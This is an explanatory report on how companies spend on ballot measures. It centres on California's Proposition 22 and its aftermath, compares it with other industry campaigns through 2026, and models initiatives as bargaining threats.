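The companies had put in $110 million by the end of October 2019. On September 4, 2020, two weeks after the appeals court suspended the order, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart each added $17.5 million, for a total of $70 million. The largest single contributions to the other side were $1 million, all from unions. The Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* puts the final totals at $204 million for the companies' side and about $16 million for the other, while Melley (2020), in *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers*, puts the unions' total at about $20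 million.

The companies' advertising mostly promoted drivers' freedom to choose their hours, and drivers delivered much of it. The California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 22*, the official ballot argument, cited "independent surveys" in which drivers preferred contractor status by four to one. KQED traced the campaign's figure to an unscientific poll on a blog for drivers. The argument also quoted William Hamm, a former state legislative analyst, who warned of longer waits, higher prices and the loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs. Hamm coauthored a study that used internal company data to predict that treating drivers as employees would eliminate 80–90% of their jobs. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services publicized the study in its *Berkeley Research Group Analysis*.

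Opponents argued that the companies were writing themselves an exemption from a law that every other business had to follow. They also argued that AB 5 didn't threaten flexibility, since nothing in it stopped an employer from letting workers choose their hours. The Legislative Analyst's Office, however, expected drivers to have less choice about when and where to work if they became employees.

The California NAACP, a civil rights group, endorsed the initiative, as did police and small business associations and the state's Hispanic, Black and Asian American chambers of commerce. The yes campaign had paid $85,000 to a consulting firm run by the NAACP chapter's president, Alice Huffman. Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren opposed the initiative, according to Daily Kos' *New poll finds a tight race in the most expensive ballot measure* (2020). KQED found that consultants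 for the yes campaign had still produced mailers in the name of nonexistent progressive groups, including one called "Feel the Bern, Progressive Voter Guide". The companies also messaged drivers and customers through their apps.

Uber and Lyft threatened to leave California, or to raise prices and cut jobs, if they lost. They had left Austin, Texas, over rules they disliked, and Lyft had come within hours of shutting down in California that August. But they had never given up a market as large as California.

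### Rival accounts of the win

In September 2020, a poll of 5,900 people by UC Berkeley's Institute of Governmental Studies found 39% of likely voters in favor of Proposition 22, 36% opposed and 25% undecided, according to Transport Topics' *Poll*. The initiative therefore already had the support of 52% of decided voters, so the rise of about 20 points to 58.6% in November overstates what the companies' spending gained. A SurveyUSA poll later in September had the initiative ahead by 45% to 31%, which is 59% of decided voters and almost exactly the final result.

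KQED reported that the institute's October poll found 46% in favor, 42% opposed and 12% undecided. The poll probably underestimated support, because if it was accurate, every undecided voter must have voted yes and some opponents must have changed their minds.

None of these polls measured opinion before the companies began spending, because they had raised about $180 million by early September and had already started advertising. The campaign probably had some effect, since support for Proposition 22 held steady or grew, while even well-funded initiatives in the data of de Figueiredo and colleagues tended to lose support.

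Mark DiCamillo, who ran the Berkeley polls, credited both the advertising and voters' reluctance to change things. That reluctance usually helps the no side, but here a yes vote kept drivers as contractors, and a no vote would have forced companies to reorganize. The court order strengthened this effect by making the consequences of a no vote more immediate.

Paul Mitchell of the data firm Political Data thought the yes side had taken over its opponents' best argument. In his survey of 23,500 people who had voted by mail, 40% of yes voters said they were ensuring that drivers earned a livable wage. The initiative guaranteed drivers more than they had as contractors but less than AB 5 promised them as employees. Opponents saw the survey result as proof of deception, but voters who compared the initiative with drivers' current situation were not simply mistaken. The campaign benefited from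 steering voters toward that comparison.

In its report on the victory, the yes campaign credited its message of flexibility, the 120,000 drivers who signed up in support, and a coalition that reflected the drivers' ethnic makeup. Greg Ferenstein of the nonprofit Tech4America suggested that voters feared what would happen to the service if the initiative failed. Ferenstein's explanation fits the geography of the vote poorly. Support reached 70% in rural counties like Shasta and Glenn, far from the apps' main markets, while 60% of voters in San Francisco, where Uber and Lyft have their headquarters, voted no. The unions didn't fully persuade even their own members' households, only 51% of which told pollsters they would vote no.

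### The seven-eighths clause and the courts

The legislature can amend Proposition 22 only with a seven-eighths vote in each chamber, or 70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators, so six senators can block any change. Earlier California initiatives had required only two-thirds or three-fifths, according to KQED. An amendment must also further the initiative's purposes, and under its text, changing the section that makes drivers contractors does not count as furthering them, so even a unanimous legislature could not make drivers employees without another popular vote.

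Several drivers and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) challenged the initiative in court in 2021. California's constitution gives the legislature "plenary power, unlimited by any provision of this Constitution" to create a workers' compensation system. The challengers argued that an ordinary initiative statute could not remove a class of workers from that system and then stop the legislature from putting them back. The trial court agreed, and it struck down the entire initiative because the text provided that if the section on contractor status was invalid, the rest would be too.

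A divided appeals court reversed that ruling in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the initiative on July 25, 2024. In *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), Justice Goodwin Liu wrote that the legislature's power over workers' compensation is not exclusive, so voters can legislate on it too. The court expressly left open whether the amendment clause could stop the legislature from later restoring workers' compensation to drivers. The companies kept their contractor model, but one of the legal arguments against the clause is still available.

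The appeals court had also removed two provisions that defined what counted as an amendment, and the supreme court did not revisit that part of the ruling. According to Manatt's *California Appellate Panel Keeps Prop 22 Alive*, the court held that both intruded on the judiciary's authority to decide that question. One of them effectively restricted laws on drivers' collective bargaining without mentioning the subject. The trade publication Restaurant Dive quotes the court's concern that accepting such language would "reward initiative proponents for drafting confusing, or even outright misleading, initiatives". The removal of the two provisions later gave the legislature a way around the seven-eighths requirement.

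### Pay and enforcement since the vote

*Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed independent evidence on pay. It covers 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Boston, Chicago and Seattle over two weeks in January 2022. It calculates pay after driving expenses and over the whole shift, including waiting time.

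| Median net pay per hour | Before tips | With tips |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger drivers, California | $7.12 | $9.09 |
| Passenger drivers, other areas | $10.64 | $12.94 |
| Delivery drivers, California | $5.93 | $13.62 |
| Delivery drivers, other areas | $0.48 | $9.87 |

California's minimum wage was then $15 for larger employers. Proposition 22's pay guarantee seems to have mattered mainly for deliveries. Two-thirds of DoorDash drivers received extra payments to reach the guaranteed minimum, compared with 5% of Uber drivers, most of whom presumably already earned more than the minimum for their engaged time. Proposition 22 may not be the reason California's passenger drivers earned less, because the study has no data from before the vote and the cities differ in other ways. The drivers studied may also not be typical, since they had all chosen to track their work with an app called Gridwise.

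Protect App-Based Drivers and Services, the companies' campaign group, publicized a much higher average of $34.46 per active hour, including tips, in *New UC Riverside Study* (2021). Much of the gap arises because active hours exclude unpaid waiting time and because Jacobs and colleagues deducted the cost of running a car.

Drivers who do not get what the initiative promised have had trouble finding anyone to enforce it. The Markup's *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law* (2024) reports that drivers had filed 54 Proposition 22 claims with the state labor department, at least 32 of which remained unresolved. After the 2024 ruling, the department said it had no authority over the claims because the drivers were not employees. The attorney general's office said it does not decide individual complaints but can sue companies that systematically break the law.

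The initiative requires the companies to raise mileage payments in line with inflation, but for two years they did not. The state treasurer's office had not published the new rates and did so only after two drivers pressed it. The back pay was potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Few drivers seem to receive the health subsidy. Instacart told reporters that about 11% of its California workers had become eligible and that 28% of those had used it, or about 3% of the total. The companies also pass some of the cost on to customers. Lyft includes a 75-cent driver benefits charge in its service fee, and Uber adds a fee to each ride and delivery. Uber says it has spent more than $1 billion on the benefits, which is more than it collected.

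### The union deal and Uber's return to the ballot

In August 2025, Newsom and legislative leaders announced a deal with SEIU, Uber and Lyft. It combined AB 1340, a union-sponsored bill that gave more than 800,000 drivers the right to bargain collectively, with SB 371, which the companies sponsored to reduce their insurance costs. *Newsom, Lawmakers Reach Deal to Allow Uber, Lyft Drivers to Unionize* (Hayek, 2025) reports that the required coverage fell from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) specifies that this coverage is for accidents with uninsured motorists.

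AB 1340 does not change drivers' status as contractors, and it covers passenger drivers but not delivery workers. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025), a union that signs up 30% of active drivers can represent all of them, unless a rival union or drivers opposed to any union also collect support from 30% and force an election. The union then negotiates one agreement for the whole industry. CalMatters' *Allow Uber and Lyft drivers to unionize* reports that labor experts and at least one other drivers' group complained that late amendments made it hard for any union except SEIU to win. *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) reports that the state labor board recognized the Gig Workers Union in September 2026.

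Proposition 22 gave the companies lasting protection on contractor status, the issue that mattered most to them. Five years later, the legislature had not changed that status, and the companies received something in return when they accepted collective bargaining.

Uber proposed another ballot initiative in 2026, this time to cap lawyers' fees and limit the medical costs that victims could recover after any car accident in California. Trial lawyers qualified a rival initiative to increase Uber's liability for sexual misconduct. Uber had allocated $78 million and the lawyers had raised about $77 million, according to CalMatters (2026). Both sides withdrew on June 25 after agreeing on a narrower law that limits medical claims from ride-hailing crashes and requires annual background checks for drivers.

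### Austin, San Francisco, Jersey City and Massachusetts

Ride-hailing and home-rental companies had fought local votes before and during the dispute over AB 5.

| Vote | What the companies wanted | Money on the companies' side and against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2015 | Airbnb: defeat stricter limits on short-term rentals | More than $8 million; less than $1 million | Won, about 55% to 45% |
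| Austin, May 2016 | Uber and Lyft: replace a city rule requiring fingerprint checks of drivers | More than $8 million; less than $200,000 | Lost, 44% to 56% |
| Jersey City, November 2019 | Airbnb: strike down new limits on short-term rentals | About $4 million; about $1 million | Lost, about 31% to 69% |
| California, November 2020 | App companies: exempt drivers from AB 5 | About $204 million; $16–20 million | Won, 58.6% to 41.4% |

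Airbnb's opponents in San Francisco put Proposition F on the ballot, which would have limited rentals to 75 nights a year and made it easier for neighbors to sue. Chris Lehane, a former aide in Bill Clinton's White House, led Airbnb's campaign against the measure and later took charge of global policy at OpenAI, as Charles Duhigg (2024) recounts in *Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster*.

Austin's city council adopted the fingerprint rule in December 2015, and Uber and Lyft paid for the petition to replace it. They stopped service in the city two days after losing the vote. In Jersey City, Airbnb paid for a veto referendum on a new ordinance that limited rentals to 60 nights a year when the owner was away.

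In Massachusetts, gig companies put about $17 million into an initiative modeled on Proposition 22, but the state's highest court kept it off the ballot in June 2022. The state constitution requires the parts of an initiative to be related, and this one combined drivers' employment status with limits on the companies' liability to people injured in accidents.

The companies tried again in 2024, while the state was taking them to trial for misclassifying drivers. That June, Uber and Lyft settled with Attorney General Andrea Campbell, agreeing to pay $175 million, guarantee drivers $32.50 per engaged hour, provide paid sick leave and drop their new initiative. The settlement did not resolve whether drivers were employees. California's guarantee that year was $19.20 per engaged hour where the state minimum wage applied, plus mileage. The better terms in Massachusetts suggest that the lawsuit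 and an uncertain ballot campaign had weakened the companies' position. In November 2024, about 54% of Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, a union-backed initiative giving drivers the right to bargain collectively. Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026) reports that the state certified the country's first ride-hailing drivers' union in May 2026.

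### What separates the wins from the losses

Spending does not explain which of the four votes the companies won. They outspent their opponents in all four, and their advantage was largest in Austin, where they lost. The threat to leave does not explain the results either, because Uber and Lyft made it in Austin and also in California, where they won.

DiCamillo's explanation, that voters prefer to keep things as they are, fits San Francisco and Proposition 22. But the companies lost in Austin and Jersey City, where they were also defending the way they already operated against a law that elected officials had just passed. In Jersey City they lost by more than two to one, despite the supposed advantage of asking for a no vote.

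The difference in what the companies offered is a more promising explanation. Proposition 22 included pay guarantees and health subsidies for drivers, so voters who sympathized with drivers could support it. In Austin the companies asked for weaker background checks than the city required, and in Jersey City they offered residents little to offset the effect of rentals on housing and neighborhoods. But Airbnb also offered little in San Francisco, and it won. There it was fighting an initiative that the mayor opposed, while in Austin and Jersey City the companies were trying to overturn city council decisions.

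These explanations are guesses that fit the results, and four votes are too few to test them. The campaigns differed in the size of the electorate, the turnout, the industry, the wording of the question and what the companies offered. The list also leaves out the Massachusetts initiative that companies dropped in 2024 and Uber's 2026 initiative, which might have lost. The companies chose where to campaign and how much to spend, so even a longer list of votes would have the strategic spending problem.

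Ballot results also did not always settle which rules the companies had to follow. Texas passed a statewide law in 2017 that overrode Austin's fingerprint rule, and Uber and Lyft returned to the city. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2016 to make Airbnb responsible for unregistered listings, less than a year after the company's victory over Proposition F. They could do so because that victory had left the city's lawmaking powers unchanged, whereas Proposition 22 wrote the companies' terms into a statute that the legislature could barely amend.

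## When large spending wins and loses in other industries

Tobacco, energy, gambling, healthcare and car companies have spent sums comparable to the gig companies' on ballot measures. They have won more often when blocking a proposal than when proposing a new law, with clear exceptions both ways. The result usually depends less on budget than on how popular the proposal was at the start and whether voters came to see it as a risk to themselves.

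The table gives the industry's side first in each pair of figures. Amounts are rounded.

| Measure | Who paid on the industry's side | What they wanted | Money for and against their position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 16, June 2010 | The utility PG&E | Change: make it harder to start public power services | $46 million; about $100,000 | Lost, 47% to 53% |
| California Proposition 56, 2016 | Tobacco companies | Block a $2-a-pack tax increase | $71 million; $35 million | Lost, 36% to 64% |
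| California Propositions 8 (2018), 23 (2020) and 29 (2022) | Dialysis companies | Block limits on clinics' revenue and new staffing rules | $111 million, $105 million and $86 million; about $20 million or less each time | Won with 60%, 63% and 68% |
| Washington Initiative 1631, 2018 | Oil companies | Block a carbon fee | $32 million; $16 million | Won, 57% to 43% |
| Massachusetts Question 1, 2020 | Carmakers | Block wider access to repair data | About $26 million; about $25 million | Lost, 25% to 75% |
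| Maine Question 1, 2021 | Avangrid and Hydro-Québec | Block a ban on their transmission line | More than $60 million; more than $25 million | Lost, 41% to 59% |
| California Proposition 27, 2022 | Online betting companies | Change: legalize online sports betting | $169 million; more than $200 million | Lost, 18% to 82% |
| Maine Question 3, 2023 | The owners of the state's two main electric utilities | Block a public takeover | About $40 million; about $1 million | Won, 70% to 30% |
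| Florida Amendment 3, 2024 | Mainly Trulieve, a marijuana company | Change: legalize recreational marijuana | About $153 million; about $34 million | Lost with 56% in favor, because it needed 60% |
| California Proposition 45, 2026 | Builders, utilities and other businesses | Change: limit environmental reviews | $41 million; $30 million | Lost, about 44% to 56% |
| California Proposition 40, 2026 | Mainly technology billionaires | Block a one-time wealth tax | $170 million; $33 million | Won, 53% to 47% |
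| California Proposition 42, 2026 | Mainly technology billionaires | Change: ban new state taxes on assets | $159 million; the same $33 million | Won |

### Industries that asked for a new law

PG&E, the largest electricity company in northern California, sponsored Proposition 16 when several local governments were planning to buy power for their residents. The initiative would have required a city or county to get approval from two-thirds of local voters before starting or expanding such a service. PG&E named it the "Taxpayers Right to Vote Act" and supplied almost all the money. The initiative's opponents could afford almost no advertising and relied on local officials, consumer groups and newspaper editorials.

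The initiative lost in most of the counties that PG&E served and did better in Southern California, where other companies supply the power. PG&E's customers may have trusted it less than other voters did. But northern California is also more liberal, and more of its local governments had public power plans to protect, so the regional difference is only suggestive evidence of distrust.

Proposition 27 failed against a much richer opponent. DraftKings, FanDuel and other companies wanted to offer online sports betting, and they emphasized in their advertisements that most of the tax revenue would go to programs for homeless people. Native American tribes, which run California's casinos, spent heavily against the measure and used some of their money to promote Proposition 26, a rival initiative to allow in-person sports betting at tribal casinos and racetracks. The tribes told voters in advertisements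 that 90% of the profits from Proposition 27 would go to companies outside the state.

In February 2022, a UC Berkeley poll found 45% of voters in favor of legalizing sports betting and 33% opposed. Polls by the Public Policy Institute of California put support for Proposition 27 itself at 34% in September and 26% in October, and it finished with 18% of the vote. CalMatters' *Most expensive loser* calculates that the companies spent nearly $10 million for each percentage point. The tribes only had to persuade voters that this version of legal betting mainly benefited its sponsors, not that gambling was wrong. Their own initiative also lost, with 33%, so months of rival advertisements may have put voters off both.

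Florida's marijuana vote shows how a loss can depend on the share of the vote a state requires. Trulieve, the state's largest seller of medical marijuana, paid for most of the yes campaign. Governor Ron DeSantis campaigned against the amendment and warned that it would leave a marijuana stench in the air (Fortune, 2024). The amendment won 56% of the vote but failed because Florida requires 60%. The same result would have passed comfortably in California, which requires a simple majority.

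### How opponents wear down an early lead

Washington's Initiative 1631 would have charged large emitters $15 per metric ton of carbon dioxide starting in 2020, raised the fee each year, and spent the money on clean energy and other environmental projects. A Crosscut/Elway poll in early October 2018 found 50% of voters in favor and 36% opposed. A month later, the initiative lost with 43% of the vote.

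Oil companies, led by BP, paid for most of the opposition. In their advertisements, they argued that drivers and households would pay more for fuel, that the initiative exempted some of the state's biggest polluters, and that an unelected board would decide how to spend the money. The initiative did exempt a coal plant already due to close and industries like steel and aluminum, which might otherwise have moved production elsewhere. The companies raised these objections without disputing climate change, so a voter who wanted action on it could vote no without feeling inconsistent.

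The $32 million probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Washington voters had rejected a carbon tax two years earlier. That initiative faced very little organized spending and won only 41%, less than Initiative 1631. The comparison is imperfect because the 2016 initiative returned its revenue through tax cuts, and some environmental groups refused to support it. Even so, many Washington voters evidently disliked paying for carbon before the oil companies' campaign.

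DaVita and Fresenius, the two largest dialysis companies, made the more alarming argument that clinics would close if voters passed initiatives in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Proposition 8 of 2018 would have limited clinics' revenue to 115% of certain costs, and the two later initiatives would have required a doctor or another qualified clinician at every clinic during treatment. The companies' advertisements showed patients who said that their lives depended on treatment. Voters could understand that missing treatment is dangerous, even though few of them know much about the economics of dialysis.

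The same union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored all three initiatives. The two sides spent $114 million on the second campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters embrace special rules for app-based drivers, reject rent control plan*. The companies spent less on each successive campaign, yet the no vote grew from 60% to 68%. Voters had heard the warnings before. Newspaper editorials also increasingly described the initiatives as part of the union's effort to organize clinic workers, which made the union's self-interest as obvious as the companies'.

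### When the same industry won once and lost once

California's tobacco taxes allow a rare comparison of two campaigns by the same companies on nearly the same question. In June 2012, Californians voted on an extra cigarette tax of $1 a pack to pay for cancer research. The Public Policy Institute of California found 67% of likely voters in favor in March and 53% in May. The measure lost by less than half a percentage point.

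Tobacco companies spent about $47 million on that campaign, roughly four times what supporters spent. One of their best-known advertisements featured a doctor in a white coat, who objected that the initiative would create a new bureaucracy and let the money leave California. She didn't defend smoking. As in Washington, the campaign criticized how the proposal would spend the money and didn't challenge its popular goal.

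In 2016 the companies spent $71 million against Proposition 56, a tax increase twice as large, and lost by 29 points. They again attacked how the revenue would be used, claiming that the measure cheated schools and enriched insurance companies. Supporters had $35 million, about three times as much as in 2012, and their main backers included doctors' and hospitals' associations. Most of the revenue would go to Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes, which pays doctors and hospitals. Having more money to answer the attacks probably helped the supporters, and the larger and younger electorate of a presidential election may have helped them too.

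Maine has a similar pair of cases. In 2021, voters considered a ban on a transmission line that would carry hydropower from Quebec to Massachusetts, partly along a new corridor cut through Maine's western forests. Avangrid, the parent of Central Maine Power, and Hydro-Québec asked for a no vote. Rejecting the ban would have let them finish the line, so voters' supposed preference for keeping things as they are worked against the companies. NextEra and other power plant owners, which stood to lose sales to the imported hydropower, funded the yes side. The ban passed with 59% of the vote.

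Two years later, Avangrid faced a proposal to buy out Central Maine Power and Versant, the state's other large utility, and replace them with a utility governed by an elected board. Central Maine Power had some of the worst customer satisfaction ratings in the country, so campaigning on its record would have been risky, and the companies focused on debt instead. They put the cost at $13.5 billion, and supporters couldn't offer a firm figure because the price would have depended on negotiations or a court. Governor Janet Mills opposed the takeover, and no rival company paid to promote it. The utilities spent less than the backers of the transmission line had in 2021 and won 70% of the vote.

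The result swung because a different side could now warn voters about an expensive, unfamiliar project. Avangrid's reputation had not improved enough to explain a change that large. Construction resumed despite the 2021 loss, after a jury found in 2023 that Avangrid had already built enough of the line in good faith to have a right to finish it.

### The most expensive votes of November 2026

Campaigns on the 164 statewide ballot measures in 2026 had raised more than $1.2 billion by October 30, including a record $798.9 million in California, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot Measure Campaigns Nationwide Raise More than $1.2 Billion in 2026* (2026). After the vote, the Turlock Journal's *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* put California's total at nearly $1 billion.

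Proposition 45 was the clearest attempt by business groups to change the law. The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored it to limit environmental reviews of "essential" projects to 365 business days and to make courts resolve lawsuits over them within 270 days. Reyes-Velarde (2026), in *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape*, reports that supporters outspent opponents $41 million to $30 million, but 55.7% of votes were against it with about 76% of ballots counted. Builders gave the yes side more than $10 million, and two large utilities gave $4.4 million.

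Supporters said faster construction would lower costs for consumers. Opponents presented the initiative as a favor to developers. The Center for Biological Diversity's *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (2026) lists freeways, dams and data centers among the projects the initiative would have helped. The opposing coalition had more than 600 groups, including unions and health workers. Its largest donor was Wendy Schmidt, who gave $10 million. Her husband, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was a major donor to Building a Better California, the committee that gave $10 million to the campaign for the initiative.

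The FPPC (2026), California's campaign finance regulator, lists $38.6 million from the opponents' top donors in this campaign, but that counts $9.1 million twice because one opposition committee gave it to another. Without the double counting, the total is $29.5 million, close to the $30 million that Reyes-Velarde reports.

Building a Better California was also the main group opposing Proposition 40, the tax on billionaires' wealth. The money against the tax came mostly from individuals protecting their own fortunes, led by Sergey Brin, although the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs gave $5 million. Hong (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that opponents spent $378.4 million on Proposition 40 and two related measures, Propositions 41 and 42, more than 10 times what the tax's supporters raised.

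The main committee against the tax named itself after "Doctors, Teachers, Small Businesses, Working Families and Public Safety". The FPPC's list of the committee's top donors shows that Building a Better California gave $158.5 million of the roughly $158.8 million total, while the California Medical Association gave $100,000. Doctors were valuable messengers against the tax because it would have raised money mainly for healthcare. Governor Newsom also opposed it, arguing that wealthy people and their businesses would leave the state.

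Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%. A switch by fewer than 3% of voters would have reversed the result, and research on campaign spending makes an effect of that size plausible. But Newsom's opposition and worries about the tax base could also explain the defeat. Californians weren't simply opposed to taxing the rich. *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (Croucher, 2026) points out that on the same ballot they approved Proposition 3, which made higher income tax rates on the top 2% of earners permanent. Proposition 3 continued a familiar tax, and no large committee opposed it.

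The passage of Proposition 42, the rival ban on new asset taxes, is the most important recent exception to the rule that big spenders struggle to pass new laws. Critics fear the ban could extend to capital gains taxes, Wallace (2026) reports in *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*. The campaign called itself "Protect Retirement & Life Savings", and almost all of its $159 million came from Building a Better California. The proposal took nothing away from most voters, since California had no wealth tax to repeal. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), but it will also have to overcome the new ban.

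Massachusetts had a close vote on Question 5, a cap on state revenue. Business groups backed the measure and unions opposed it, according to Lisinski (2026), *Deep-pocketed donors flood the ballot-question field with cash*. It lost after days of counting, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts voters reject ballot Question 5*. On the same ballot, marijuana retailers successfully defended the state's cannabis law against repeal.

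### Conditions that favor industry money, and their exceptions

The most common advantage in these campaigns is defending existing law, which helped the dialysis companies, the oil companies and Maine's utilities. After losing in the legislature, California's bail bond companies gained the same advantage by forcing a veto referendum on a 2018 law abolishing cash bail. Voters rejected the law in 2020, before it took effect.

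The Massachusetts carmakers had this advantage too and lost by 50 points. In 2012, voters had backed the principle that independent garages should get the information they need to repair cars, and the 2020 initiative extended it to data that newer cars send wirelessly. The carmakers warned that criminals could use the data to track drivers, but voters could see the initiative as protecting a choice they already had. Auto parts retailers and repair shops also raised almost as much money as the carmakers. Propositions 22 and 42, by contrast, passed even though they were new laws, but they promised to preserve something familiar. Voters therefore seem to care more about what they expect to change in their own lives than about which side wants to amend the law.

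A confusing or costly proposal gives opponents more to attack, as the carbon fee and the Maine takeover did. The Massachusetts initiative was also highly technical, and Proposition 56 openly raised a tax, but both passed. Car repair is easy to understand even if wireless data isn't, and most Californians didn't smoke, so they wouldn't pay the tax. Complexity and cost seem to hurt a proposal most when voters can't tell how much they personally will have to pay.

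Large spenders also benefit when their opponents have little money, but less than one might expect. PG&E faced almost no paid opposition and lost. Arizona's largest electric utility won more than two-thirds of the vote in a 2018 fight over a renewable energy initiative, even though the billionaire Tom Steyer funded the opposing group. That fight cost $65.0 million, according to Ballotpedia. PG&E may have lost partly because California mails both sides' arguments to voters, which lets even a campaign with little money reach them with a simple objection. In PG&E's case, the objection was that "the electric company wrote this to stop competition."

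A company's case can be easier to believe when it comes from people voters trust more than the company, such as the patients in the dialysis advertisements and the doctor in the 2012 tobacco campaign. Proposals with trusted supporters can still lose. The betting companies had three tribes and several big-city mayors on their side, but many more tribes opposed Proposition 27. Initiative 1631 lost despite support from Washington's governor, unions, tribes and Bill Gates. Endorsements probably count for less when respected people appear on both sides.

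Sponsors also try to make their self-interest less obvious. PG&E talked about taxpayers, the betting companies talked about homeless people, and food companies concealed their role in Washington's 2013 vote on labeling genetically modified food. But the dialysis companies won three times even though voters could easily see who was paying to defeat the initiatives. Obvious self-interest may hurt a company more when it asks voters to pass a law than when it warns them against one. Voters can fear that a clinic will close even if they distrust DaVita, but they have little reason to give PG&E the law it wants if they distrust the company.

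None of these conditions is necessary or sufficient, and they overlap. An industry that meets several of them has a better chance of winning, but these cases cannot show how much each one adds.

### The campaigns missing from the famous cases

Journalists remember ballot campaigns that set spending records or ended in upsets, so the well-known cases don't represent most measures, which attract far less attention. Ballotpedia (2025) reported just before the November 2025 election that only 13 of that year's 30 statewide measures had drawn any campaign contributions, and that a single California measure on congressional districts accounted for 93% of the money. A table of expensive fights is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company spends $2 million on an obscure local measure.

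The selection also leaves out easy wins. Proposition 28, a California initiative for arts and music education, was so popular in 2022 that nobody filed an official argument against it, and its supporters needed little money. Four of the table's five attempts to change the law failed, but that doesn't show how often companies fail when they ask for new laws.

Some industry victories don't appear in election results because the measure never reaches the ballot. In 2026, a coalition backed by landlords asked Massachusetts's highest court to remove a rent control initiative from the ballot. Early polls had shown voters leaning toward rent limits, but the court removed the initiative because it contained a religious exemption that the state constitution didn't allow, as The Real Deal's *Rent control measure slashed from Massachusetts ballot* (2026) reported.

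## Ballot measures as bargaining threats

A company can gain from a ballot measure that never reaches a vote, because the legislature may offer it concessions to withdraw the measure. According to Ballotpedia, sponsors in California have withdrawn 19 initiatives, five of them in 2026, since a 2014 law made late withdrawals possible. CalMatters reports that interest groups use initiatives as leverage this way every election cycle.

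### What a threat is worth

Suppose a company values its measure at V dollars, expects to win with probability p and would spend C on the campaign. On average, going to the ballot is worth pV − C to the company, so it should accept any deal worth more than that. If V is $400 million, p is 0.5 and C is $100 million, the ballot is worth $200 million minus $100 million, or $100 million, which is a quarter of the measure's full value. C excludes the cost of collecting signatures, because the company has already spent that money by the time it bargains.

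The answer depends heavily on the chance of winning. Since 1911, 410 initiatives have qualified in California and 141 of them (about 34%) have become law, not counting those of November 2026 (Walters, 2026, *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*). The table keeps V at $400 million and varies the other values.

| Situation | Chance of winning | Campaign cost | Smallest deal worth taking |
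|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 50% | $100 million | $100 million (25% of V) |
| Average odds for a qualified initiative | 34% | $100 million | $36 million (9%) |
| A well-funded rival measure | 40% | $150 million | $10 million (2.5%) |
| A hostile public | 20% | $100 million | Anything, because a campaign would lose $20 million on average |

A rival measure can also threaten the company with a new loss. If the rival had a 30% chance of passing and would cost the company $200 million, going to the ballot would be worth $60 million less to the company on average. With even odds on its own measure, the company should then accept a deal worth $40 million. The trial lawyers' rival initiative put this pressure on Uber in 2026. The two sides spent more than $50 million on television before they made a deal, according to Politico's *Newsom signs deal to avoid Uber, attorneys ballot fight*. Uber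 gave up its proposed cap on lawyers' fees.

Opponents gain from a deal too. If the measure would cost them L and they would spend D to fight it, they should be willing to give up to pL + D to avoid the vote. With even odds, an L of $400 million and a D of $50 million, that comes to $250 million. Any deal worth between $100 million and $250 million then leaves both sides better off, assuming each dollar the company gains costs its opponents a dollar.

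The threat works only if the other side believes the sponsor would go to the ballot. Legislators who see polls like those in the table's last row can refuse to offer anything. Sponsors therefore have a reason to sound more determined than they are. CalMatters' *Real estate tax-cut proposal pulled from ballot in last-minute deal* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the president of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, an anti-tax group, declared negotiations over its real estate tax initiative dead and accepted a deal hours later. The legislature put a milder constitutional amendment on the ballot in place of the initiative.

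Bargaining can also fail. The union behind Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, offered that same month to accept a 2% tax instead of 5%, and Governor Newsom refused. The initiative had been popular earlier in the year, but it lost in November. Almost any deal would have been better for the union, though it may not have received an acceptable offer.

### The soda industry's threat to local taxes

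In 2018, soda companies that wanted to stop California cities from taxing sugary drinks backed a much broader initiative. It would have required a two-thirds vote, instead of a simple majority, for all local taxes and fees, according to KFF Health News' *Under Pressure, California Lawmakers Ban Soda Taxes For 12 Years*. Cities would have found it harder to pay for libraries and public safety. The industry spent $8.9 million on the measure, KFF Health News reports.

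On June 28, the last day to withdraw initiatives, Governor Jerry Brown signed a 12-year ban on new local soda taxes, and the sponsors dropped their initiative. Brown believed that soda taxes protected children's health, but mayors across the state had called him in support of the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bans local soda taxes* (2018). Four cities kept their existing soda taxes. State Senator Scott Wiener, who voted against the ban, accused the industry of "aiming a nuclear weapon at government in California", as Fortune (2018) reported.

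Wiener's complaint fits the model. The initiative would have cost local governments far more than a soda tax cost the industry, so L was much larger than V. A sponsor in that position can demand nearly everything it wants, even if the initiative is more likely to fail than to pass. It can also choose a measure for the damage passing it would do, whether or not it cares about the subject. A later bill to undo the ban died in the legislature.

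### A citizen's threat against technology companies

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, used the same deadline in 2018 to get a privacy law that technology companies did not want. His initiative would have let consumers find out what personal information businesses collected about them and stop its sale, and would have made businesses more liable for data breaches. Comcast, AT&T, Amazon and Google were among the opponents, and many people expected the initiative to pass, according to IIABCal's *Legislative Update* (2018), a newsletter for insurance agents.

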